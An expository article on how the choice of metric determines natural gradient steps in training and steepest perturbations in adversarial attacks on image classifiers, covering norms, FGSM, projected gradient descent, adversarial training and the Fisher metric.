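# The choice of metric in natural gradient methods and in the geometry of adversarial perturbations

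## What a gradient, a metric and an adversarial example are

Natural gradient descent is a method for training statistical models such as neural networks. Like ordinary gradient descent, it changes a model's parameters in small steps that lower the model's error, but it measures the size of a step differently and therefore takes different steps. Adversarial perturbations are small changes to a model's input, such as faint changes to the pixels of a photograph, that make the model give a wrong answer. A metric is a rule for measuring small steps. Natural gradient descent requires choosing a metric on the space of the model's parameters, and deciding which perturbations count as small requires choosing one on the space of its inputs.

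### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image written out as a long list of numbers, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Its output also depends on another long list of numbers, the weights θ, which training adjusts. A neural network first turns x into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

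pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Training requires a single number that measures how bad an answer is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.665 and the picture does show a cat, the loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. If the picture shows a horse, which the classifier gave a probability of about 0.09, the loss is about 2.41. The loss falls to zero as p approaches 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

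The loss depends on both θ and x, so we can differentiate it with respect to either. For example, a two-class classifier might have one score, wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and give the correct class probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀx)). The derivatives of the loss are then −(1 − p)x with respect to the weights and −(1 − p)w with respect to the input. With w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 1), the score is 1 and p is 0.73. The weight derivatives are (−0.27, −0.27), so raising either weight a little would lower the loss. The input derivatives are (−0.54, 0.27), so someone who wants to raise the loss would lower x₁ and raise x₂.

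Training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights θ, and an attack uses the derivatives with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a neural network, gives both. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), presents training and attacks as near mirror images. Training minimises the loss over θ for given data, while an attack holds θ fixed and maximises the loss over a change δ to the input.

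### Why a list of derivatives is not yet a direction

Let g be the list of partial derivatives of the loss. A small step d changes the loss by approximately gᵀd = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …. This formula alone doesn't determine which step is steepest, because doubling a step doubles its effect, so the comparison only makes sense between steps of the same size.

Suppose the gradient is g = (3, 1) and steps are measured in a suitably small unit. The step (1, 0) raises the loss by 3 and the step (0, 2) raises it by 2. Their ordinary lengths are 1 and 2, so they raise the loss by 3 and 1 per unit of length, and the first step is better. If the loss stays the same but movement in the second coordinate counts for only a quarter of its ordinary length, the steps have lengths 1 and 0.5. They then raise the loss by 3 and 4 per unit of length, so the second step is better.

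Always using ordinary length does not avoid the choice of metric, because ordinary length depends on the coordinates chosen to describe the problem. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, illustrate this with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contour lines on a map. This works on an undistorted map, but on a sheared map it gives a different route up the same mountain.

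Surace and colleagues' simplest algebraic example has one variable, with the cost (x − 1)² and a starting point of x = 2. The derivative there is 2, so plain gradient descent decreases x at a speed of 2 (times the learning rate). If we instead run gradient descent on √x and translate the result back into x, the speed is 16. With one variable, this choice changes only the speed, but with several variables it can also change the path. Surace and colleagues show this by using gradient descent to fit a bell curve to a target. Describing the curve's width by its standard deviation, its variance or the inverse of its variance gives three different sets of paths to the same answer.

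### Ways to measure a step

A *norm* is a measure of a vector's size. Roughly, it requires that only the zero vector has size zero, that doubling a vector doubles its size, and that the size of the sum of two vectors is never more than the sum of their sizes. The vector (3, 4) has size 5 in the Euclidean norm, or ℓ2, which is ordinary length. It has size 4 in the maximum norm, or ℓ∞, which is the largest absolute value of any entry, and size 7 in the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

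An *inner product* combines two vectors into one number and defines both lengths and angles. The most familiar is the dot product aᵀb. A more general form is aᵀGb, where G is a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that aᵀGa is above zero for every nonzero a. Two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product is zero, so whether they are perpendicular depends on G. For example, the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0, but if G weights the second coordinate four times as much as the first, their inner product is 1 − 4 = −3 and they are no longer perpendicular.

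A *Riemannian metric* supplies such a matrix G at every point of a space, and G may vary from point to point. A small step d has length √(dᵀGd). For example, one degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres anywhere on Earth, but one degree of longitude falls from about 111 kilometres at the equator to about 56 at 60 degrees north. The entry of G for eastward movement therefore shrinks towards the pole.

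This choice leaves a lot of freedom. Surace and colleagues note that a metric on n variables has n(n + 1)/2 separate functions, which is 307,720 for a small greyscale image of 784 pixels. But not every norm comes from a Riemannian metric. The steps of length one under a matrix G form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, while under the maximum norm they form a square or a cube, which no G can produce. This matters for adversarial examples because much of that research uses the maximum norm.

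*Eigenvectors* describe the shape of the ellipsoid. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It sends (1, −1) to itself, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. If this matrix is the metric, a step of ordinary length 1 has length √3, about 1.73, along the first direction and length 1 along the second. For any metric, a step of given ordinary length is longest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

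Classifiers output probabilities, so one may also want to measure how far a step moves a probability distribution. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). From a distribution q to a distribution p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Grosse (2021), in *Metrics*, a chapter of lecture notes on neural network training, notes that it is not a true distance, since the order of the distributions matters. With q = (0.9, 0.1) and p = (0.5, 0.5), KL(q‖p) is 0.37 and KL(p‖q) is 0.51. Grosse adds that it behaves more like a squared distance than a distance. For example, the divergence from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.020, while from (0.55, 0.45), half as far away, it is 0.005, a quarter as much. For a small step d, the KL divergence is therefore very nearly a constant times dᵀGd, where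 G is the Fisher information matrix.

### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network output a label of their choice, and for every image they tried they found one that was hard to see. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits Biggio and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples independently in the same year. It also lists earlier instances, going back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and including studies of spam filters in 2004.

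A comparison in Szegedy and colleagues shows that the size of a change alone explains very little of the harm it does to a network's accuracy, which comes from the change's direction. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 per pixel, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for people to read but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

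*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an example using a photograph of a panda. Each pixel value was moved up or down by 0.007, with the sign chosen to raise the loss. That amount corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified it differently. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the new label as "gibbon". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same panda and uses the same definition of an adversarial example, an input x̃ that is classified wrongly and lies at a very small distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a natural image x.

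How small a perturbation must be depends on the *threat model*, the set of assumptions about what an adversary wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an adversary with no limits could replace the whole picture. The usual limit is a *budget* ε: the adversary may submit any input x′ whose distance from x, in a stated norm or metric, is at most ε. The budget has no meaning unless the norm is specified. Carlini and colleagues therefore hold that an attack on a defence claimed to be robust up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm has to stay within 1.5 in that norm. A successful attack measured in the maximum norm instead may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

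One can score a classifier by fixing the budget ε and looking for the highest loss within it, or by looking for the smallest distance at which the answer becomes wrong, as Szegedy and colleagues did.

*Adversarial training* builds the first of these into learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

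where y is the correct label. In practice the algorithm takes a batch of training images, searches for the worst perturbation of each within the budget, and then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels. An early version in Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though against a fast attack that takes a single step. Stronger attacks are a harder test. With a search of many steps, the 2017 paper reached 89% accuracy on attacked digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. NIST still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, and notes that it is expensive and usually costs some accuracy on clean inputs.

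### The problem that training and attacks share

Adversarial training nests a search over inputs inside a search over weights. In both searches, each step should change the loss as much as possible while staying within a size limit. In symbols, the step d should make gᵀd as large as possible for an attack, or as far below zero as possible for training, while the size of d stays under the limit. For training, the limit may be explicit, as in the trust region methods that Grosse describes, which cap how far each update can move from the current weights. For an attack, the limit is the budget. Once g and the measure of size are fixed, the best direction can be calculated.

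The distance measure serves different purposes in training and in an attack. In training, a metric is worth using if it makes a network learn faster or end up more accurate than another metric would, even if two sets of weights that are close under it are not "really" alike. In an attack, using the measure also assumes that all inputs within the budget are nearly the same and should get the same answer. Carlini and colleagues state this explicitly as an assumption behind the usual definition. If the assumption fails, and the perturbation has turned a 3 into something that people would read as a 7, then a classifier that answers "7" is correct.

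A claim of that kind needs other support, because a low loss cannot provide it. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel in their handwritten digits to change by 0.25, a quarter of the full range. They defended this large budget on the grounds that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Carlini and colleagues observe that in malware detection the change to a program may not need to be small, provided that the program still does harm.

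## How the choice of metric fixes the steepest direction

### The best step of a given length

Take a gradient g, a metric G and a small length ε. Among all steps d with dᵀGd = ε², we want the one that makes gᵀd, the approximate rise in the loss, as large as possible. The standard tool for maximising something under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra number λ that ties the constraint to the quantity being maximised. At the best step, the derivatives of

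gᵀd − (λ/2)(dᵀGd − ε²)

with respect to d are all zero. Those derivatives are g − λGd, so Gd = g/λ, and multiplying by the inverse of G gives

d = G⁻¹g / λ

The constraint supplies λ. Putting this d into dᵀGd = ε² gives gᵀG⁻¹g / λ² = ε², so λ = √(gᵀG⁻¹g) / ε. The steepest step and its gain are therefore

d = ε G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)  and  gᵀd = ε √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

The vector G⁻¹g is the *natural gradient*. Training uses the same step with a minus sign. Mallasto, Dela Haije and Feragen (2019) derive the training formula this way in *A Formalization of The Natural Gradient Method for General Similarity Measures*, where the multiplier sets the learning rate. Grosse gets the same direction by adding a distance penalty to the loss instead of capping the distance. If G is the identity matrix, G⁻¹g equals g, and the formula gives ordinary gradient descent.

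Let the loss have gradient g = (3, 1), and let the metric G be diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so that movement in the first coordinate counts for three times its ordinary length. The plain gradient points along (0.949, 0.316). The natural gradient is (3/9, 1/1) = (0.333, 1), which points along (0.316, 0.949). Steps of G-length ε in these two directions raise the loss by 1.10ε and 1.41ε, respectively. Steps of ordinary length ε raise it by 3.16ε and 1.90ε. The natural gradient is therefore the steepest direction when length is measured by G, and the plain gradient is the steepest under ordinary length.

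The two directions in this example are 53 degrees apart. The angle between them is always less than 90 degrees, because gᵀG⁻¹g is positive for every metric and every nonzero g. A small enough step against the natural gradient therefore lowers the loss whichever metric we choose, though the metric affects the route and the speed.

### What a change of coordinates does

Suppose new coordinates x̃ describe the same points as x. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones, so that a small step d̃ in the new coordinates is the step d = Jd̃ in the old ones. The loss changes by the same amount in either description, which requires

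g̃ = Jᵀg

The step also has the same length in either description, which requires

G̃ = JᵀGJ

Together these give G̃⁻¹g̃ = J⁻¹G⁻¹g, which is the old natural gradient written in the new coordinates. Plain gradient descent ignores G̃ and uses g̃ as the step. In the old coordinates, that step is JJᵀg, which differs from g unless JJᵀ is the identity, as it is for a rotation.

A list of derivatives and a step are different kinds of object, because a derivative is measured in loss per unit of a coordinate and a step is measured in units of the coordinate. Grosse compares using one as the other to a type error in programming, and gives an example of a linear model with time as an input. When time is in minutes, the derivative for its weight is 2, and a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the weight by 0.02. If we record time in seconds instead, the inputs become 60 times larger and the equivalent weight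 60 times smaller. The derivative is now 120, so the new weight falls by 1.2, which is 72 in the old units. Changing the unit makes the step 3,600 times larger, although the model and the data are the same.

The same factor, J², explains why, for the cost (x − 1)² in Surace and colleagues, gradient descent on √x starts out eight times faster than descent on x. If y = √x, then x = y² and J = 2y, so J² = 4x, which is 8 at the starting point x = 2 and falls to 4 near the minimum at x = 1. With time t and learning rate η, descent on x follows x = 1 + e^(−2ηt), and descent on √x follows x = 1/(1 − ½e^(−8ηt)). Descent on √x covers half the distance to the minimum in about a seventh of the time. To get the original path while working in √x, we would have to use the transformed metric, G̃ = 4y².

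With two coordinates, the direction changes as well. In the sheared-map example, suppose the mountain rises due north, so its contour lines run east to west. A mapmaker shears the map by moving each point to the right by as much as it lies to the north. The contour lines stay horizontal, so the mountaineer's planned route runs straight up the page. But a step straight up the page is a step north-west on the ground, which must be 1.41 times as long as a step due north to gain the same height. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the metric corrects the direction. For this shear, the metric G̃ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) and the gradient g̃ on the map is (0, 1), so G̃⁻¹g̃ is (1, 1), which leans to the right on the page and runs due north on the ground.

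One can also look for coordinates in which the plain gradient is already the natural gradient. *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2012) shows that for a constant G these coordinates are φ = G^(1/2)θ. Whitening is a signal-processing term for rescaling and mixing variables until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Sohl-Dickstein's example is a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at (3θ₁ + θ₂/3, θ₁/3). Moving θ₁ shifts the centre about nine times as far as moving θ₂, and in nearly the same direction. The metric is the Fisher matrix, with rows (9.11, 1) and (1, 0.11). At a starting point of θ = (1, −1), with the true values at (0, 0), the plain gradient is (8.11, 0.89). Descent therefore changes θ₁ about nine times as much as θ₂, and it lowers θ₂ when it should raise it. The natural gradient is (1, −1), so a step against it moves straight toward the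 true values. Plain descent is also slow because the loss curves nearly 7,000 times more sharply along one eigenvector of the matrix than along the other.

The natural gradient gives the same path in all coordinates only if we transform the metric G along with them. Any initial G will then give the same invariance, so invariance doesn't determine which metric to use. Sohl-Dickstein states that no choice of G is uniquely correct. Surace and colleagues observe that dividing each variable by its mean or maximum, a common way to remove its units, only replaces an arbitrary learning rate for each variable with an arbitrary normalising constant.

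### Norms that have no matrix

The maximum norm is not defined by a matrix G, but it still has a steepest step. For any norm, the *dual norm* of g is the largest value of gᵀd over all steps d of size one. The largest gain from a step of size at most ε is therefore ε times the dual norm of g. Under a Riemannian metric, the dual norm is the square root of gᵀG⁻¹g derived above.

We can find the best step under the common norms by looking at what each one limits. The maximum norm, ℓ∞, limits each coordinate separately. Every coordinate can use the whole budget, so the best step moves each one by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The ℓ1 norm limits the total movement, so the best step uses all of it on the coordinate with the largest derivative. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, lies between these, and its best step follows the gradient. For g = (3, 1) the results are:

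| Measure of size | Steepest step | Gain | Dual norm of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (ε, ε) | 4ε | ℓ1 norm: 3 + 1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.95ε, 0.32ε) | 3.16ε | ℓ2 norm: √(9 + 1) |
| ℓ1 | (ε, 0) | 3ε | ℓ∞ norm: the larger of 3 and 1 |
| G with diagonal (9, 1) | (0.24ε, 0.71ε) | 1.41ε | √(9/9 + 1/1) |

In general, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The same ε allows more movement under one norm than under another, so these gains do not show that the maximum norm is the most dangerous. The step (ε, ε) has ℓ2 size 1.41ε and ℓ1 size 2ε. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) compares norms by keeping the typical change per pixel fixed. With d pixels, this multiplies the ℓ2 bound by √d and the ℓ1 bound by d. Doing the same for the two coordinates here gives gains of 4ε under ℓ∞, 4.47ε under ℓ2 and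 6ε under ℓ1, which reverses the order.

Unlike ordinary length, the maximum norm depends on how the axes are oriented. Rotating the axes leaves the plain gradient step unchanged, but it turns the cube of steps that the maximum norm allows. For the gradient g = (3, 1), the steepest ℓ∞ step of size ε is (ε, ε). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the step becomes (1.41ε, 0) in the original coordinates. An ℓ∞ budget on an image therefore depends on using the individual pixels as the axes.

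### From the sign step to projected gradient descent

The *fast gradient sign method* is the ℓ∞ row of the table applied to an image. Goodfellow and colleagues replace the loss around the input x with its linear approximation and find the best perturbation within the maximum-norm budget, which is

η = ε sign(∇ₓ loss)

One run of backpropagation computes all the derivatives, and the sign function replaces each one with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the derivative is zero). This method produced the panda example.

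For a two-class linear classifier such as logistic regression, the worst perturbation can be found exactly, because the loss depends on the input only through the score wᵀx. This perturbation moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight (or with it, for the other class), which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. The same method also works on neural networks, although they are not linear. With ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 photographs, a convolutional network had an error rate of 87% and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

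The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes two other one-step attacks. "Fast Gradient L2" divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, so it matches the ℓ2 row. "Fast Gradient L∞" divides the gradient by its ℓ∞ norm, which gives a different step from the sign vector. For g = (3, 1) the step is (ε, 0.33ε), which respects the ℓ∞ budget but gains only 3.33ε, because it uses only a third of the change allowed in the second coordinate.

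*Projected gradient descent* repeats such steps. Mądry and colleagues write it as

x ← Π( x + α sign(∇ₓ loss) )

with the gradient recomputed at the current x each time. Here α is a step size smaller than the budget, and Π is a projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection simply resets any pixel that has moved by more than ε to the limit. On handwritten digits they took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, starting from a random point within the budget.

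The projection and the step can use different norms. For example, an attacker could take ordinary gradient steps and still project onto an ℓ∞ budget. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they move every pixel by α, however small its derivative, which makes the step size easier to set. The budget defines the threat model, and the norm used for the step affects only how well the search works within that budget.

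More steps find more damaging perturbations. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy was 56.1% after a single sign step, 50.0% after seven smaller steps and 45.8% after twenty. They also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, although the end points lay far apart. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. The searches could still have missed isolated points with a far higher loss.

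### Why the gain grows with the number of pixels

The dual norm may explain why changes too small to see can have large effects. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the gain is ε times a sum with one term for every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this. For a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step changes the score by εmn. The step's maximum norm is ε however many inputs there are, so with enough inputs, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score.

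Random changes mostly cancel. Suppose each weight has size 0.1 and each of 10,000 pixels moves by 0.01. The sign step changes the score by 10, while moving each pixel up or down at random typically changes it by about 0.1. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that strong random noise does far less damage than faint adversarial changes. It also fits a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which training on digits with random changes of ±ε left an error rate of 86.2% against the sign attack, far above the rate after adversarial training.

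The argument is less certain for neural networks than for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that popular network designs behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. One example is the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They take the success of their attack, which needs little compute, as evidence for this view and against earlier suggestions that extreme non-linearity causes adversarial examples. By 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as generally accepted.

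*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the premise directly by locating every boundary between the linear pieces of a ReLU network along a straight line through the input space. An image and its fast-gradient-sign version lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed significantly more boundaries than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. It does rule out the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. But the attack only needs the loss to keep rising, which it can do across many linear pieces, and a count of boundaries does not measure how much the slope changes at each one.

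Simon-Gabriel and colleagues keep the explanation based on gradients but correct its arithmetic, because weights in real networks tend to be smaller when there are more inputs. Training usually starts with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. Typical weights therefore shrink as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, and the effect of the sign step grows as d × 1/√d = √d. In the numerical example, going from 100 to 10,000 pixels reduces the weights from 0.1 to 0.01. The effect of the sign step rises from 0.1 to 1, while the effect of random changes stays at about 0.01.

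Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for deep networks of fully connected and convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged, and for every ℓp norm when the budget keeps the typical change per pixel fixed. The proof assumes that ReLUs block half of their inputs whatever the weights are. It also assumes that the weights are random with mean zero and the standard variance, independent across layers, and uncorrelated when they enter the same unit. Standard initialisation guarantees the conditions on the weights, but training breaks them, so for trained networks the theorem only gives a prediction to test. The theorem also doesn't cover residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers.

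For the test, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size. Adversarial training weakened the growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about that point.

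This experiment bears on a rival explanation, that the data cause the vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues credit Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Shafahi and colleagues (2019) with showing that robust classification gets harder in high dimensions if the data spread out evenly over many of them. They object that photographs do not, since neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. The enlarged images support this objection. They contain no more information than the originals, and a network that averaged each block of copied pixels would be no more vulnerable than before. The trained networks still became more vulnerable, so the increase came from the networks and how they were trained. The data may still contribute to the vulnerability that remains at a fixed image size.

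A second set of experiments compared networks that differed in training method and strength of regularisation. Vulnerability followed the average size of the input gradient almost exactly, whatever the training method. To first order, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images is the same as adding ε/2 times the dual norm of the input gradient to the loss. An ℓ∞ attack corresponds to a penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and an ℓ2 attack to a penalty on its ℓ2 norm. Once the budgets were rescaled, the two penalties gave nearly identical results for robustness, probably because the two norms of the gradient were almost proportional across these networks, so reducing one reduced the other.

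Whether an attack succeeds depends on how much it changes the logits relative to the gap between them, so a large gradient alone does not make a network vulnerable. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes both their gradients and the gaps between them ten times larger, and leaves every classification unchanged.

### How far the formula reaches

The derivation approximates the loss as linear over the whole step and G as constant. Both approximations become exact as the step size approaches zero, but neither holds for a step of ordinary size unless the problem has a special form, as logistic regression does.

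In training, the natural gradient therefore loses some of its independence from coordinates. For the cost (x − 1)² at x = 2, with ordinary length in x as the metric, a learning rate of 0.01 takes x to 1.98, while the natural gradient step in √x, with the transformed metric, takes it to 1.98005. With a learning rate of 0.5, the results are 1 and 1.125. Sohl-Dickstein notes that G almost always varies with the parameters, so usually no single set of coordinates is whitened everywhere, and recommends treating G as constant for one step at a time. This works as long as G changes slowly.

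An attacker has less freedom to shorten the step, because the threat model sets the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range in the experiments where gradients predicted vulnerability well. Mądry and colleagues used 8 out of 255 brightness levels, about 3%, for CIFAR-10. They found that as the budget grew, perturbations lined up less with the gradient at the original image, and some successful ones pointed partly against it. Networks trained on large single sign steps learned to resist those perturbations but had no robustness to projected gradient descent. With smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that a single step found nearly the same examples as projected gradient descent's longer search.

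When the budget is very large, the single step can miss an attack that needs no gradient. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% against the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.7, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. But an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

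## The Fisher metric, its rivals and the reasons for choosing one

Under the usual metric for a network's weights, two settings of the weights are close if they give nearly the same output probabilities, however much the weights themselves differ.

### The Fisher matrix and the KL divergence

Let p(y|x, θ) be the probability that a classifier with weights θ gives to the label y for an input x, and let s be the gradient of log p(y|x, θ) with respect to the weights. The *parameter Fisher metric* is the matrix

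F = average over x of Σ_y p(y|x, θ) s sᵀ

The sum runs over all labels and weights each one by the classifier's probability for it, so it doesn't use the correct labels. (Differentiating with respect to x instead gives the input Fisher metric.) The average runs over some distribution of inputs. According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014), an exact average over an idealised bell-shaped distribution is feasible for a network with no hidden layers, but nobody has shown how to compute one in high dimensions for even slightly larger networks, so in practice the average runs over the training inputs.

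The first section's two-class classifier has the score wᵀx and gives one label the probability p. Its s is (1 − p)x for that label and −px for the other, so a single input contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ to F. With w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 1), p is 0.73 and a step d has squared length 0.197(d₁ + d₂)². The step (0.1, 0.1) has length 0.089, but (0.1, −0.1) has length zero because it leaves the score unchanged. Adding a second input such as (1, 0) gives every nonzero step a positive length.

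The Fisher matrix is also what remains of the KL divergence when the step is small. Expanding log p to second order in d gives

KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ+d) ≈ −dᵀ(average of ∇log p) − ½ dᵀ(average of ∇²log p) d

where the averages use labels drawn from p_θ. The average of ∇log p is Σ p (∇p/p) = Σ ∇p, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The second derivative ∇²log p equals ∇²p/p − ssᵀ, and Σ ∇²p is zero for the same reason, so its average is −F. This leaves

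KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ+d) ≈ ½ dᵀFd

Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence changes only its terms of third order and above. In the example, the step (0.1, 0.1) raises p from 0.731 to 0.769. The KL divergence is 0.0038 in one direction and 0.0037 in the other, and ½dᵀFd is 0.0039.

Shun'ichi Amari proposed natural gradient descent in 1998. The update is

θ ← θ − α F⁻¹ ∇loss

with learning rate α. In much of the literature "natural gradient" means this case, G = F, though the formula G⁻¹g works for any metric. By the KL expansion, Amari's update follows the direction that lowers the loss most for a given small change in the output distribution.

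### Independence of the parametrisation

One argument for the Fisher metric is that plain gradient descent depends on how we parametrise the model. Song, Song and Ermon (2018), in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*, list independence of the parametrisation among the natural gradient's advantages, and their online overview of the paper shows how the Fisher matrix provides it for a line fitted to noisy data. If we write the slope as 2μ instead of θ, the derivative of the loss doubles and the Fisher matrix quadruples. The natural gradient in μ is therefore half as large as in θ, and both versions lower the slope by the same amount.

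The argument assumes that the parametrisation is arbitrary, which is often untrue. Song and colleagues mention network architectures and normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, as reparametrisations that are often critical to the success of plain gradient methods. Making an optimiser independent of the parametrisation removes the benefits of a good one along with the harm of a bad one.

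Independence of parametrisation doesn't single out the Fisher metric either. As the previous section showed, any metric will do if we transform it correctly. When a formula builds the matrix from the model, applying it in the new parameters must give the correctly transformed matrix, and Martens shows that this holds for a family of formulas. Let J_f be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Any average of J_fᵀ A J_f qualifies, where A is an invertible matrix that doesn't depend on the parametrisation. A change of parameters multiplies J_f on the right by the derivative of the change, so the average transforms correctly.

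The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss that Newton's method uses, does not qualify because it does not follow the rule for changing variables. For the cost (x − 1)², the second derivative is 2. If we use √x as the variable instead, the rule requires the second derivative to be 16 at x = 2, but it is 20. The difference of 4 is an extra term that comes from the curvature of the change of variable. This term is zero only if the change is linear (up to a constant shift) or the gradient is zero.

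### Chentsov's theorem

A stronger requirement does single out the Fisher metric. Suppose someone records each day as "rain" or "dry". A second observer also tosses a fair coin on rainy days and records "rain, heads", "rain, tails" or "dry". The short record is a *sufficient statistic* of the long one because the coin's result adds no information about the chance of rain. The requirement is that a change in the chance of rain should have the same length for both records.

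For a finite set of outcomes, the Fisher metric gives a small change dp the squared length Σ dpᵢ²/pᵢ. If the chance of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the squared length is 0.0001/0.5 + 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0004. Suppose a longer record splits rain into two equally likely outcomes. The probabilities then start at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and change by (0.005, 0.005, −0.01), and the Fisher squared length is still 0.0004. The ordinary squared length, Σ dpᵢ², is 0.0002 for the original record and 0.00015 for the longer one.

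Chentsov's theorem, which Li and Montúfar (2018), in *Natural Gradient via Optimal Transport*, cite as a classic result, states that the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric with this invariance, up to a constant factor. The proof for finitely many outcomes is short:

- At the uniform distribution over n outcomes, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, so the squared length of a step must be a constant c(n) times Σ dᵢ².
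- Splitting every outcome into k equal parts replaces each dᵢ by k entries of dᵢ/k. Equal lengths then require c(nk) = k c(n). By the same argument c(nk) = n c(k), so c(n) is a fixed constant c times n.
- Now let the probabilities be fractions, pᵢ = mᵢ/N. Splitting outcome i into mᵢ equal parts gives the uniform distribution over N outcomes, where the squared length is cN Σ mᵢ(dᵢ/mᵢ)² = c Σ dᵢ²/pᵢ.
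- If the metric varies continuously, the formula holds for all other probabilities too.

The first step shows that the theorem assumes outcomes are interchangeable labels. Suppose a classifier's classes include cat, dog and lorry, and that dog and lorry start out equally likely. Moving a probability of 0.01 from cat to dog then has the same length as moving it from cat to lorry. Someone who thinks that mistaking a cat for a lorry is the bigger change has a reason to reject the assumption.

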